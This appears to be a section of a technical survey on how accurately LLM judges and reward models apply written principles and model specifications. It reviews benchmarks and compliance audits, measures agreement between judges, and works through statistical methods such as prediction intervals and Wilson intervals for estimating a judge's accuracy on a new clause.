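### Reward models and unseen principles

Written principles about text quality resemble most specification clauses more closely than bans on images do. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 such principles for *RewardAnything*, covering content, logic, structure, style and tone. One is to favour clear, concise language without jargon. They set aside 50 for a benchmark, RABench, and used the other 150 to train RewardAnything-8B, a reward model that is given a principle before it ranks responses.

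For each prompt in the benchmark, ten language models wrote responses intended to follow the principle. Four judges then ranked the responses, and the researchers kept the longest ordering in which at least three judges supported every preference. Two people checked each result. The benchmark has 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

| Grader | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier reward models (three) | 63.0% to 71.4% |
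| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |

RewardAnything started as Qwen3-8B, so training on 150 principles improved its accuracy on 50 others by about 11 points. The real gain may be smaller, because missing or unreadable answers may have lowered the measured accuracy of Qwen3-8B, and of Gemini too. When there are no ties, a rank correlation called Kendall's $\tau$ equals $2A - 1$, where $A$ is the pairwise accuracy. This holds almost exactly for most of the graders, but Qwen3-8B's $\tau$ of 0.53 implies an accuracy of 76.5% and Gemini's implies 80%, both higher than their measured accuracies.

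The labels also favour some graders. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were on the panel that produced them. Yu and colleagues built RewardAnything's training labels in a similar way, so part of its success could come from skill at predicting the panel. The human check removed rankings that looked wrong, but people who see a finished ranking may accept one they wouldn't have produced themselves.

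A model can score well on RABench without reading the principle on every pair. When Yu and colleagues trained and tested their model without any principles, it was still right on 67.4% of pairs. Reading the principle adds about 15 points. The stronger models among the ten probably wrote better prose and also followed the principle better, so the response that is better overall is often the correct choice. General quality wouldn't help on a set of flip pairs, in which the same two responses swap ranks when the principle changes.

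The training method mattered as much as the data. When the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training on the same examples, accuracy fell to 62.3%, below the untrained model's. They take this as a sign that the model memorised its examples. When the trained model graded without reasoning, its accuracy fell to 73.9%.

### Finding the violation in a long conversation

RABench grades whole responses against one stated principle. A developer with a long specification also needs a judge that can work out which clause applies. *COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 318 simulated customer service conversations for airlines, health care and insurance, averaging about 17 turns.

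The researchers gave the judge the original guidelines and gave the simulated agent a version with about 30% of the workflow steps replaced by incompatible ones. A reply that follows a replaced step violates the original one, so the replacement determines the label. For instance, the agent might keep talking to a caller who has asked for a human, when the original guideline calls for an immediate transfer. For each turn, the judge had to name the guideline that applied and say whether the agent had violated it.

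The table gives results for health care. The judge is scored as correct on a compliant turn only if it also names the correct guideline, but on a violation it only has to flag the turn, for any reason.

| Judge | Compliant turns right | Violations caught | Conversations with every turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.4% | 94.8% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 77.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.3% | 90.4% | 39.4% |
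| Kimi K2.5 | 79.4% | 89.5% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 57.0% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3% | 26.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 87.1% | 88.7% | 45.7% |

The scores in the last column look worse than they are, because a judge has to get every turn in a conversation right. Health care conversations have on average about 12.5 compliant turns and 4.2 violations. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent, its accuracy on single turns would let it judge a whole conversation correctly only 14% of the time. It did so 28% of the time, so its mistakes cluster in certain conversations.

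Yang and colleagues selected the violations for difficulty. They kept a doctored step if it changed the agent's behaviour and a model checking for compliance missed it. Ordinary violations should be easier to catch, so these figures shouldn't serve as estimates of how many a judge would miss in normal use.

GPT-5, whose mistakes the researchers reviewed by hand, was too strict with compliant turns and too lenient with violations. The researchers conclude the same about judges in general, but this doesn't fit Claude and Kimi, which correctly judged a larger share of violations than of compliant turns.

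GPT-5's most common mistake was choosing the wrong guideline, which accounted for 57% of the 208 reviewed errors on compliant turns and 70% of the 256 on violations. This can be harmless when the turn is compliant. In one case, GPT-5 matched a polite goodbye to the rule about transferring callers, but its verdict of "no violation" was still correct. The mistake is serious on violations because the bad reply often resembled a different step in the workflow, where it would have been acceptable, so GPT-5 judged it compliant.

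Some of GPT-5's other errors on compliant turns did come from being too strict. It marked turns as violations because the agent had paraphrased wording that the guideline allowed it to paraphrase, or because the caller had not confirmed a step that needed no confirmation. In health care, GPT-5 overlooked evidence in 31 of its 117 reviewed misses, usually by failing to notice that the agent had left out an action, such as asking for a document.

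The fine-tuned judge is the best evidence here that small judges can learn to apply new rules. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,400 airline examples with reasoning written by GPT-5. In health care, which was not in the training examples, the share of violations it caught rose from 26% to 89%, and in insurance it rose from 32% to 87%. It caught more violations than GPT-5 in all three industries.

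However, the same software generated the guidelines and violations in all three industries, so the judge could have learned what a doctored step tends to look like. Comparisons with other judges also don't show clearly how much accuracy it lost in the new industries. On complete conversations, the fine-tuned judge was 2 points ahead of Gemini for airlines and about 11 to 12 points behind in the other two, which suggests a loss, but its lead over GPT-5 grew.

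Ordinary reward models did badly at flagging turns, with the best reaching about 60% on compliant turns and 50% on violations. The researchers treated a positive score from the classifiers as a pass, and a different cut-off might have improved the results.

### Which criteria judges get wrong

A developer can give the judge one clause at a time so that it doesn't have to search for the relevant one. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy on this simpler task. Each of its 3,486 items has an instruction, a real model's response and one criterion drawn from the instruction, and the judge decides whether the response meets the criterion.

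The items are all difficult to some degree, because of how the researchers chose them:

1. Four judges graded each response against its full checklist of criteria. The researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. The same judges graded the disputed criteria one at a time. Those on which they now agreed became the Easy set.
3. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' arguments about the rest. If both reached the same verdict, the item went into the Hard set.

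The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for the judges that took both sets.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |

On the Hard set, GPT-5.1 scored 72.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%. o3 had an advantage because it helped set the labels. In a separate check on disputed cases, this labelling method matched human labels 85.4% of the time. If that holds for the Hard set, a judge that agreed perfectly with people would score only about 85%, so the best judges may have little room to improve their scores on this set.

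Accuracy varied less with the kind of criterion than with the choice of judge. Averaged over the four judges in the table, accuracy ranged from 75% to 82% across 13 kinds of criterion.

| Kind of criterion | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Completing the task | 74.7% |
| Keeping to an assigned role or persona | 75.6% |
| Meeting a standard of quality | 76.4% |
| Staying within a topic | 76.9% |
| Following a format | 78.4% |
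| All kinds | 79.1% |
| Style and tone | 81.1% |
| Putting things in the right order | 81.3% |
| Consistency across turns | 82.5% |

Pan and colleagues name the first five as common failures and note that most of them lack a clear standard. Format may not belong in the group, since it is less than a point below the average. Tone is above the average, which agrees with the results from native speakers. Averages can also hide a particular judge's weakness. GPT-4o was right on only 61% of criteria about order, while gpt-oss-120b was right on 95%.

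Grading one criterion at a time seemed to help a great deal. On a sample of items, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it graded each criterion separately and 70.4% when it graded the whole checklist at once, reasoning first in both cases. Without reasoning, the figures were 75.5% and 63.4%. But the researchers selected items on which checklist grading produced disagreement, and took the Easy labels from judges grading one criterion at a time. Both choices favour grading criteria separately. That method probably is better, but a random sample of criteria would likely show a smaller gain.

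### Do graders read a new rule or fall back on old ideas?

The optimistic view is that a capable language model can apply a rule it has never seen, because it already understands instructions. Results from two benchmarks support this. On RABench, GPT-4.1 was about 15 points more accurate on new principles than a model that saw no principle. On CompliBench, Gemini 3 Pro detected more than 90% of violations of invented workflows in all three industries.

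The pessimistic view is that a grader relies mostly on familiar ideas of harm or quality, and that the written rule changes its verdicts only slightly. The image guardrails that gave the same verdict under opposite policies fit this view best. The model trained without principles also fits, because it shows how well a grader can do with a general sense of quality and no written rule.

Much of the conflict between results comes from testing different graders. Small models and guardrails trained for safety fail most clearly to follow a changed rule, while large general models do best. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only 12% of the held-out flip pairs right on images, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the general models, got 56%.

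A high score on one kind of rule also doesn't show how a grader will handle another. Most principles in RABench reward qualities readers would like anyway, such as clarity or a relevant example, and a grader can do fairly well on them from habit. Flip pairs include permissions for things that models usually learn to block, so a grader relying on habit gets one side of every pair wrong.

None of these studies tests large current judges on flip pairs made from text responses and clauses about behaviour. Researchers could build such pairs from RABench's materials by taking two of its principles that conflict, such as one favouring brevity and one favouring detail, and having judges rank the same responses under each.

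Without that test, it is safest to assume that a judge's mistakes will favour the kinds of answer it usually rates highly. The hospital's same-day-visit rule agrees with good medicine, so those habits will usually lead to the verdict the rule requires. The risk is that the judge passes a fluent, kind answer that leaves out the same-day-visit advice. OpenAI's refusal clause conflicts with the judge's habits more directly, because a judge that relied on a general sense of safety would pass a refusal that lectures the user.

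## Audits that grade models against published specifications

The flip pairs and invented workflows came with correct verdicts, so researchers could count a judge's mistakes. An audit of a published specification uses real clauses written by a developer or regulator, but it usually starts without correct verdicts. The auditors ask a judge whether each model complies and report the answers as findings about the models. How much readers can trust those findings depends on how the auditors checked the judge.

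### From a document to a score

Most of these audits follow five steps:

1. Split the document into clauses.
2. Keep the clauses that a model can obey or break in a single response.
3. Write prompts, often called probes, that give a model the chance to break each clause.
4. Collect the models' responses and have a judge decide whether each one complies.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score for each model.

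For SpecEval, Ahmed and colleagues took 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot from Google. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 prompts for each statement, and 16 models answered them. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the responses.

The main result is how well each developer's model follows that developer's own specification, as judged by the developer's own model. Anthropic's model scored 81.6%, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. Each score comes from a different specification and a different judge, so the scores don't show which model behaves best.

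Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications, financial regulations and AI laws. They tested 397 of them with four prompts each: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and a request that puts pressure on the model to break the rule. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, marked each response as compliant (0), marginal (0.5) or a violation (1). If $\bar v_i$ is the average mark on rule $i$ and $w_i$ is the rule's weight, a model's compliance score is

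$$\text{CAS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i \bar v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Rules worded with "must" have a weight of 5, and rules worded with "should" have a weight of 1.5. A model that breaks a "must" rule on one prompt in four and a "should" rule on two in four scores $1 - (5 \times 0.25 + 1.5 \times 0.5)/6.5 = 0.69$. (Rhodes and Singer believe they were the first to measure leading models against their own developers' specifications, but SpecEval had already done so.)

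### Mistakes made before the verdict

Three language models chose the rules for BMMS by voting on whether an AI assistant could obey or break each one in a single response or tool call. To check the votes, a domain expert judged 60 of the rules on the same question without seeing the models' votes.

| Source of the rule | Kept rules the expert would also keep | Dropped rules the expert would have kept |
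|---|---|---|
| Developers' specifications | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 10 of 18 |
| Conduct regulation | 4 of 6 (66.7%) | 0 of 2 |
| Analytical guidance | 2 of 4 (50.0%) | 0 of 6 |
| AI laws and acceptable-use policies | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 |

The 94.4% is the share of rules kept from developers' specifications that one person thought belonged in the test. It is based on 18 rules and does not measure how accurately the judge applied them. The 50.0% is based on only four rules, and its 95% interval runs from 15% to 85%.

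The last column shows that a compliance score covers only part of a specification. The share that an audit can cover may be small. For *TenetBench*, an audit based on Russian codes of professional ethics, Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) read 745 clauses and judged that the text of an answer could violate only 21% of them.

Extraction can also change a rule. The expert found that 53 of 56 extracted rules faithfully stated the original obligation, but that some had lost a qualification. One rule covered how the assistant should handle instructions from other AI agents, and the extracted version omitted that the assistant need not follow them. A judge given the shortened rule could flag a response that the full rule allows.

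Losing an exemption from a clause inflates the measured violations, as in Rhodes and Singer's example, but losing a qualification that adds a requirement reduces them. If OpenAI's refusal clause lost its ban on preaching, for example, a judge would pass preachy one-sentence refusals that the full clause forbids. Rhodes and Singer's conclusion that lost qualifications always inflate the measured violations is therefore too broad.

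The choice of prompts can build a judge's mistakes into the test. In the algorithm that Ahmed and colleagues publish, GPT-4.1 answers each candidate prompt and a judge, also GPT-4.1, scores the answer from 1 to 5. Prompts whose answers score below 3 go into the test set first. (Their main text instead describes sampling evenly across the scores.)

Suppose a model breaks a clause on 20 of 200 candidate prompts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The judge flags 18 real violations and 9 compliant answers. If the auditors keep only those 27 prompts, the model complied on a third of them, and the same judge will probably flag it on those prompts again.

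Auditors sometimes write part of the rule themselves. Anthropic's and Google's documents contained only brief statements, so Ahmed and colleagues expanded the wording and added examples of good and bad responses. Their scores therefore measure compliance with the documents as the auditors understood them.

### Judges that read the same clause differently

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where a specification gives unclear guidance. They took a list of 3,307 values, such as business optimisation or sticking to the task, and had language models write requests that each set two of them against each other. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph with no caveats, promising that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

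Three judges received OpenAI's full Model Spec and decided whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35.5% for o3. Agreement among the judges, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42.

| Judges | Same verdict |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% |
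| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |

Given how often the judges disagreed, their average accuracy can't have been above about 86%, assuming each response had a correct verdict. The three pairs of judges disagreed on 32.5%, 27.6% and 23.2% of responses, which adds up to about 83%. Each two-to-one split counts as a disagreement in two pairs, so the judges split on half that total, or about 42% of responses. At least one judge was wrong on each of these, and the average would reach 86% only if the majority was right every time.

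A small difference between judges' averages is weak evidence that they agree on individual responses. o3 and Gemini flagged almost the same share of responses but disagreed about 23% of them. In SpecEval, most judges' average scores were within 5 points of the mean across judges, and the largest gaps between two judges were a little over 9 points. Disagreement over individual responses could have been far more common than these gaps suggest.

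Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between judges to their interpreting the specification differently. One user wanted a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change. Claude flagged the course outline because omitting established theories sacrifices factual accuracy, while o3 passed it because everything in it was true. Another user asked how a bank decides whom to lend to, and the assistant gave a simplified example. o3 flagged the response for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude passed it as educational. Neither judge was consistently stricter, so moving a threshold wouldn't make them agree.

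The rule for combining the judges' verdicts has a large effect on the results. Zhang and colleagues measured how often all five OpenAI models failed to comply with the specification in the scenarios where the models' answers differed most. The rate was 9.7% when they used the judges' majority verdict and 49.4% when a flag from any one judge was enough.

These requests were designed to be hard to judge, so judges probably agree more often on ordinary ones. But developers often write new clauses because of conflicts like the ones in these requests.

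### When every judge agrees

Ahmed and colleagues recommend averaging the verdicts of several judges. Averaging helps when the judges make different mistakes, but not when they share a misreading of what the developer meant by a clause.

Under one clause in OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm. It should also avoid advice that could cause immediate injury if wrong, admit its lack of expertise, and offer only "generic advice that is common knowledge or a general best practice". In one test prompt, a user's friend has swallowed water and is unconscious beside a pool. Nobody else there knows CPR, an ambulance is on its way, and the user asks for the steps.

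Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 explained how to perform CPR. All three judges marked every response as a violation because the instructions were detailed and the disclaimers inadequate. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the judges followed the clause's narrow wording and missed its intent, since CPR could save the friend's life.

The judges' reading is defensible, because bad CPR can injure someone and the clause asks for generic advice. All nine verdicts are right if OpenAI meant the wording literally, but wrong if the purpose of preventing harm takes priority over the wording. Only the author of the rule can settle this, as with the disputed answers in the Thai bar exam.

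Agreement between judges can therefore suggest that they are accurate, but can't prove it. *AgentStripes* (2026), which grades the maturity of AI agents, reports that in earlier research on ten software annotation tasks, agreement among models predicted their agreement with people. The paper concludes that consistency among judges "predicts but does not replace" agreement with human raters.

### Why rankings survive a change of judge

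Rhodes and Singer had Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 grade a sample of the responses that Claude Opus 4.5 had already graded. On average, Gemini gave scores 0.037 higher than Claude's, and GPT-5.4 gave scores 0.098 lower. The score for one model, Gemma 2 9B, varied by 0.216 depending on the judge.

The order of the seven models barely changed from judge to judge. Gemini and GPT-5.4 ranked them identically, and each differed from Claude on one of the 21 pairs, which gives a Kendall's $\tau$ of $(20-1)/21 = 0.905$. The two models in that pair were 0.02 apart. Rhodes and Singer conclude that the audit can rank models reliably, and that anyone quoting an absolute score should give the range across judges.

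*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. The study tested 26 models on nine requirements from a code for chatbots' social behaviour, such as not flattering users and not claiming human experiences. When GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the new ranking of models had a rank correlation of at least 0.96 with the old one. Violation rates ranged from 13.8% for Grok 4.7 to 67.3% for Grok 3, and such a wide spread makes a stable ranking easier to achieve.

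A stable ranking is weak evidence that the judges are accurate. If a model complies on a share $c$ of responses, a judge passes

$$c \times \text{specificity} + (1-c)\times(1-\text{sensitivity})$$

of them. This rises with $c$ whenever sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. Any judge slightly better than guessing will therefore rank models correctly, given enough responses and the same error rates on every model. The table shows the share of responses that three made-up judges would pass.

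| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Model complying 90% of the time | 70% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.90 | 0.95 | 86.5% | 69.5% | 52.5% |
| Strict | 0.90 | 0.70 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 40.0% |
| Lenient | 0.30 | 0.95 | 92.5% | 87.5% | 82.5% |

All three judges agree perfectly on the ranking, although the lenient one misses 70% of violations.

The ranking can be wrong if a judge's error rates vary from model to model, for instance because it favours its own developer's models. Rhodes and Singer found little sign of this. When they replaced the Claude judge, the change in the Claude models' scores differed from the average change across all models by at most 0.045, and not consistently in one direction.

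Rhodes and Singer found that judges agreed less about weaker models. A replacement judge gave the same verdict as Claude Opus 4.5 on up to 85% of responses from the Claude models, but on only 64% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They suggest that weaker models write more borderline responses. That may be true, but raw agreement would fall anyway as violations became more common. Two judges who flag responses at random agree on 82% of them if each flags 10%, but on only 52% if each flags 40%. A chance-corrected measure would help separate the two explanations.

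The choice of judge also affects the paper's finding that GPT-4o fails 70.7% of the firm rules that apply to it in OpenAI's specification. A rule counts as failed if the judge finds a violation on any of its four prompts. GPT-4o's violation rate per prompt was 36.2%. On the 40 prompts that all three judges graded, the rate was 35.0% with Claude as judge, 22.5% with Gemini and 42.5% with GPT-5.4.

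Counting by rule also raises the false-alarm rate. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of compliant responses and each rule is tested with four responses, a model that never breaks a rule would still appear to fail $1 - 0.95^4 = 18.5\%$ of the rules. As a judge, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged none of Claude Haiku 4.5's 88 responses to prompts about firm rules in Anthropic's constitution, but its false-alarm rate on OpenAI's rules could be different.

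### How many verdicts people checked

The audits differ greatly in how much human grading supports them. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), included in the table, audits an AI agent against its system prompt, the instructions its developer gives it.

| Audit | Graded by models | Graded by people |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 37,760 responses | 60, by three annotators |
| Rhodes and Singer | Up to 1,588 responses per model | None (one expert checked 60 rules) |
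| *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* | 17,930 turns of conversation | 200, by two coders |
| Anichkov and colleagues | 9,450 answers | 1,860, by three annotators and an adjudicator |

SpecEval had humans check 60 responses, which came from three models answering one prompt for each of 20 OpenAI statements. Three responses per statement are too few to tell whether the judges can apply any particular statement. Humans did not check any responses for the other 26 OpenAI statements or the other two documents.

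The annotators, whom Ahmed and colleagues hired through an online platform, hardly agreed at all. The table gives each annotator's average Cohen's kappa.

| Annotator | With the other annotators | With the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Third | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ahmed and colleagues explain that kappa is low because most responses were compliant. They emphasise that the judges agreed with each annotator at least as well as the other annotators did. But with so few violations among the 60 responses, these figures could depend on one or two of them.

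| Flagged by both | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 86.7% | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 90.0% | 0.44 | 0.88 |

One more shared flag would raise kappa from 0.07 to 0.26, a larger change than any difference between the two columns of SpecEval's results. Those results are therefore too uncertain to show that the judges are as good as people. An annotator who agrees with the others no more than chance would predict may also have misapplied the clauses, so matching that annotator would not show that a judge is accurate.

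The last column gives Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that some auditors prefer when one verdict is much more common than the other. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement as $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of responses that the two raters flag. Here, chance agreement is 18% under AC1 and 82% under kappa. AC1 can be high even when the annotators share only one of their six flags, so a developer who wants to catch violations also needs to see the shared flags.

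Anichkov and colleagues checked their judge much more thoroughly. They fixed its model and instructions before collecting any human labels, so they couldn't adjust it until it matched. Specialists then graded 1,200 answers to requests that conflict with a professional code and 660 answers to similar but legitimate requests. The judge agreed with the final human labels on whether an answer violated the clause, with an AC1 of 0.92 in both groups. Kappa was 0.84 on the conflicting requests but 0.66 on the legitimate ones, where only about 14% of answers were violations, which is closer to what a well-behaved assistant would produce.

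In this check, the judge and the specialists both saw a description of how each request was meant to lead to a violation, which may have pushed them towards the same verdict. A hospital's judge would not have such descriptions. When the researchers removed this description and a related one from 300 cases that the judge had called violations, the judge changed its verdict in 13% of them.

The labels also depended on how the researchers settled disputes. Of the answers to legitimate requests, 13.6% counted as violations under the adjudicator's decisions and 18.9% under a majority vote of the three annotators. The judge flagged 12.3%, so it looks well calibrated against the adjudicator but lenient against the majority vote.

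A judge could also agree with people by spotting answers that look unprofessional, without using the clause. Anichkov and colleagues tested for this by replacing the clause in 300 cases that the judge had called violations. The judge changed its verdict to "not violated" 91% of the time when the new clause came from another profession's code, and 69% of the time when it came from the same code. The lower figure is not necessarily a fault, because a person who read 30 of the same-code replacements found that 9 applied to the case. The judge clearly used the clause, but the test covered only changes from violation to compliance, so it can't show whether the judge would reject an answer it used to pass if a new clause forbade it.

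### Do judges grade concrete clauses better?

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that detailed definitions cut disagreement between model judges by up to 57-fold. Most of the remaining disagreements came from cases where more than one provision applied and the definitions didn't settle what the user intended. Zhang and colleagues studied much the same kind of conflict.

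The paper also claims that language models follow written definitions more faithfully than human annotators, who fall back on intuition. That may be right if the developer wants the text applied literally. But the paper's "golden labels" come from a consensus of language models, which can't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

Evidence on accuracy is weaker. Pan and colleagues found only small differences between kinds of criterion. In *TenetBench*, the judge answered three questions about each response to a conflicting request: whether it carried out the requested action, whether it violated the clause, and whether it refused or gave a warning. The judge's kappa with the human labels was 0.73 on the first question, 0.84 on the second and 0.88 on the third, even though the first sounds more concrete than the second. Some of that difference may come from how common each verdict was,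 since the AC1 figures were all between 0.89 and 0.93.

A developer can approve a judge separately for each clause instead of guessing which clauses are easy to judge. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* describes a similar approach, in which the researchers labelled each turn of a conversation on twelve features, such as whether the agent challenged the user. They accepted a model for a feature only if its agreement with the human labels came within 0.05 of the agreement between the two human coders. A mid-priced model qualified for ten features, and a more capable one, Claude Sonnet 5, qualified for the other two. An average across all twelve could have hidden the mid-priced model's two failures.

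The same problem applies to the nine requirements in *EUDAIMONIA*. A judge can look for a word like "we" that implies the chatbot is human, but to recognise undue deference it has to determine whether the user's belief was questionable. A stable overall ranking doesn't show that the judge can do both.

Concrete wording can also make a judge consistently wrong. Suppose the hospital rewrites its rule to require the assistant to tell patients with certain symptoms to "see a doctor today". Almost any judge could check for that advice, and judges would rarely disagree. But if the assistant tells a patient with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, a judge that follows the wording would flag the answer as a violation.

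## Estimating accuracy on a clause that no benchmark covers

Suppose the hospital's developer has tested a judge on 20 other clauses and now wants to know how accurate it will be on the same-day-visit rule. The developer can predict this from the judge's accuracy on the 20 clauses or pay people to label some of the hospital's own answers. The prediction costs nothing extra, but it is much less precise than an estimate from even a modest number of labels.

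### Treating the tested clauses as a sample

A drug's effect varies between trials, so medical researchers who combine trials estimate the likely range of the effect in a new trial, called a prediction interval, as well as the average effect. The same method works for a judge's accuracy, with clauses in place of trials.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the judge's accuracy averages 0.85 over the 20 clauses, and that its true accuracy varies from clause to clause with a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard error of the average is $0.08/\sqrt{20} = 0.018$, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.81 to 0.89. That interval is for the judge's average accuracy over many clauses, not for its accuracy on the hospital's one clause.

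*When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual formula for a new case:

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the average, $SE$ is its standard error, $\hat\tau$ is the standard deviation between clauses and $k$ is the number of clauses. The multiplier $t_{k-2}$ is about 2.10 for 20 clauses. The interval is $0.85 \pm 2.10 \times 0.082$, or 0.68 to 1.02. Testing more clauses would reduce $SE$ but not $\hat\tau$, so even with 1,000 clauses the interval would start at 0.69.

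An accuracy of 1.02 is impossible, so it's better to calculate the interval on the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. An average of 0.85 becomes 1.73, and a standard deviation of 0.08 becomes roughly $0.08/(0.85 \times 0.15) = 0.63$. The interval on this scale runs from 0.38 to 3.09. Converted back, it covers accuracies from 0.59 to 0.96, so the judge could be wrong on anywhere from 4% to 41% of answers under the new clause.

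*Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a medical review, used a similar calculation for proportions and did not pool studies when the prediction interval was wider than 10%. The judge's interval is 37 points wide, so by that standard its average of 0.85 would not be worth reporting.

Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) propose also reporting the share of comparable studies expected to pass a given threshold, in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*. This is useful to a developer who needs a minimum accuracy. In the example, the judge would score below 0.75 on about 16% of comparable clauses.

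### Noise in the tested clauses

The example assumes that the developer knows how much the judge's true accuracy varies, but a test measures accuracy on a limited number of items. With 20 items per clause, chance alone produces a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{20}} = 0.08$$

A judge that was equally accurate on every clause would therefore show the same spread of 0.08. Subtracting the variance due to chance would leave no variance between clauses, and the interval for a new clause would shrink to about the width of the interval for the average.

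The developer shouldn't trust that narrow interval, because with only 20 clauses the same results are also compatible with a true standard deviation as high as about 0.085. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, say that even when the estimated variation between studies is zero, it is reasonable to assume some exists. Testing more items per clause would show whether the variation between clauses is real. With 200 items per clause, chance would produce a standard deviation of only 0.025, so an observed spread of 0.08 would have to be mostly real.

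The 95% is also only an average over many such intervals. In simulations by Mátrai and colleagues with few studies, most intervals covered nearly all of the true effects, but others covered far fewer. A developer who has tested five clauses can't tell which kind they have.

### When the new clause is unlike the tested ones

A prediction interval applies to a new clause only if the new and tested clauses can be treated as random draws from the same collection. That assumption is often doubtful. Auditors tend to test clauses that a single response can violate, while developers often write new clauses to settle disputes that the old ones left open. A new clause may also permit something that judges usually flag, or require knowledge that none of the tested clauses needed.

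Such a prediction can be badly wrong. Someone who had tested LlamaGuard 4 only on social media rules would have predicted a narrow range of scores on rules from the EU's AI Act, and its actual score was far below that range.

A developer can check the method by leaving out each tested clause in turn and predicting the judge's accuracy on it from the other 19. The measured accuracy should fall outside the predicted interval for about one clause in 20. If it does so for many more, the intervals are too narrow. But this only shows whether the tested clauses resemble each other, so 20 clauses about tone could pass the check and still be a poor guide to accuracy on a clause about medical urgency.

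### What local labels buy

Suppose doctors label 100 of the hospital's answers under the new rule, and the judge is right on 90. For a measured accuracy $\hat p$ on $n$ items, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. This gives about 0.83 to 0.94, a third of the width of the prediction from other clauses, and it doesn't require the new clause to resemble any other.

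With just 20 labeled items for the new clause, the developer could estimate the judge's accuracy on it about as precisely as from results on the other clauses. At an accuracy of 0.85, a measurement on 20 items has a standard error of 0.08, which equals the standard deviation between clauses in the example. Testing the other clauses on thousands of items each would not give a more precise estimate for the new clause than those 20 labels.

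However, overall accuracy can hide whether the judge catches violations. If the assistant breaks the rule on 1% of answers, 100 random answers contain one violation on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. The table shows what the developer can learn about sensitivity from different numbers of labelled violations.

| Violations labelled | Violations caught | 95% interval for sensitivity |
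|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21% to 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |

Finding 50 violations at random would take about 5,000 labels, so the developer has to look for them or construct them.

A developer can't estimate the judge's sensitivity by labeling only the answers it flagged, because the violations it missed are among the answers it passed. Suppose the judge grades 10,000 answers, of which 100 are violations, and catches 90 of them. If its specificity is 0.95, it passes 9,415 answers, including the 10 violations it missed. If the developer labels every flagged answer and 300 of the passed ones, they will probably find no violations among the 300. But that result is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 1% among the passed answers, which would mean 94 missed violations and a sensitivity of only 49%.

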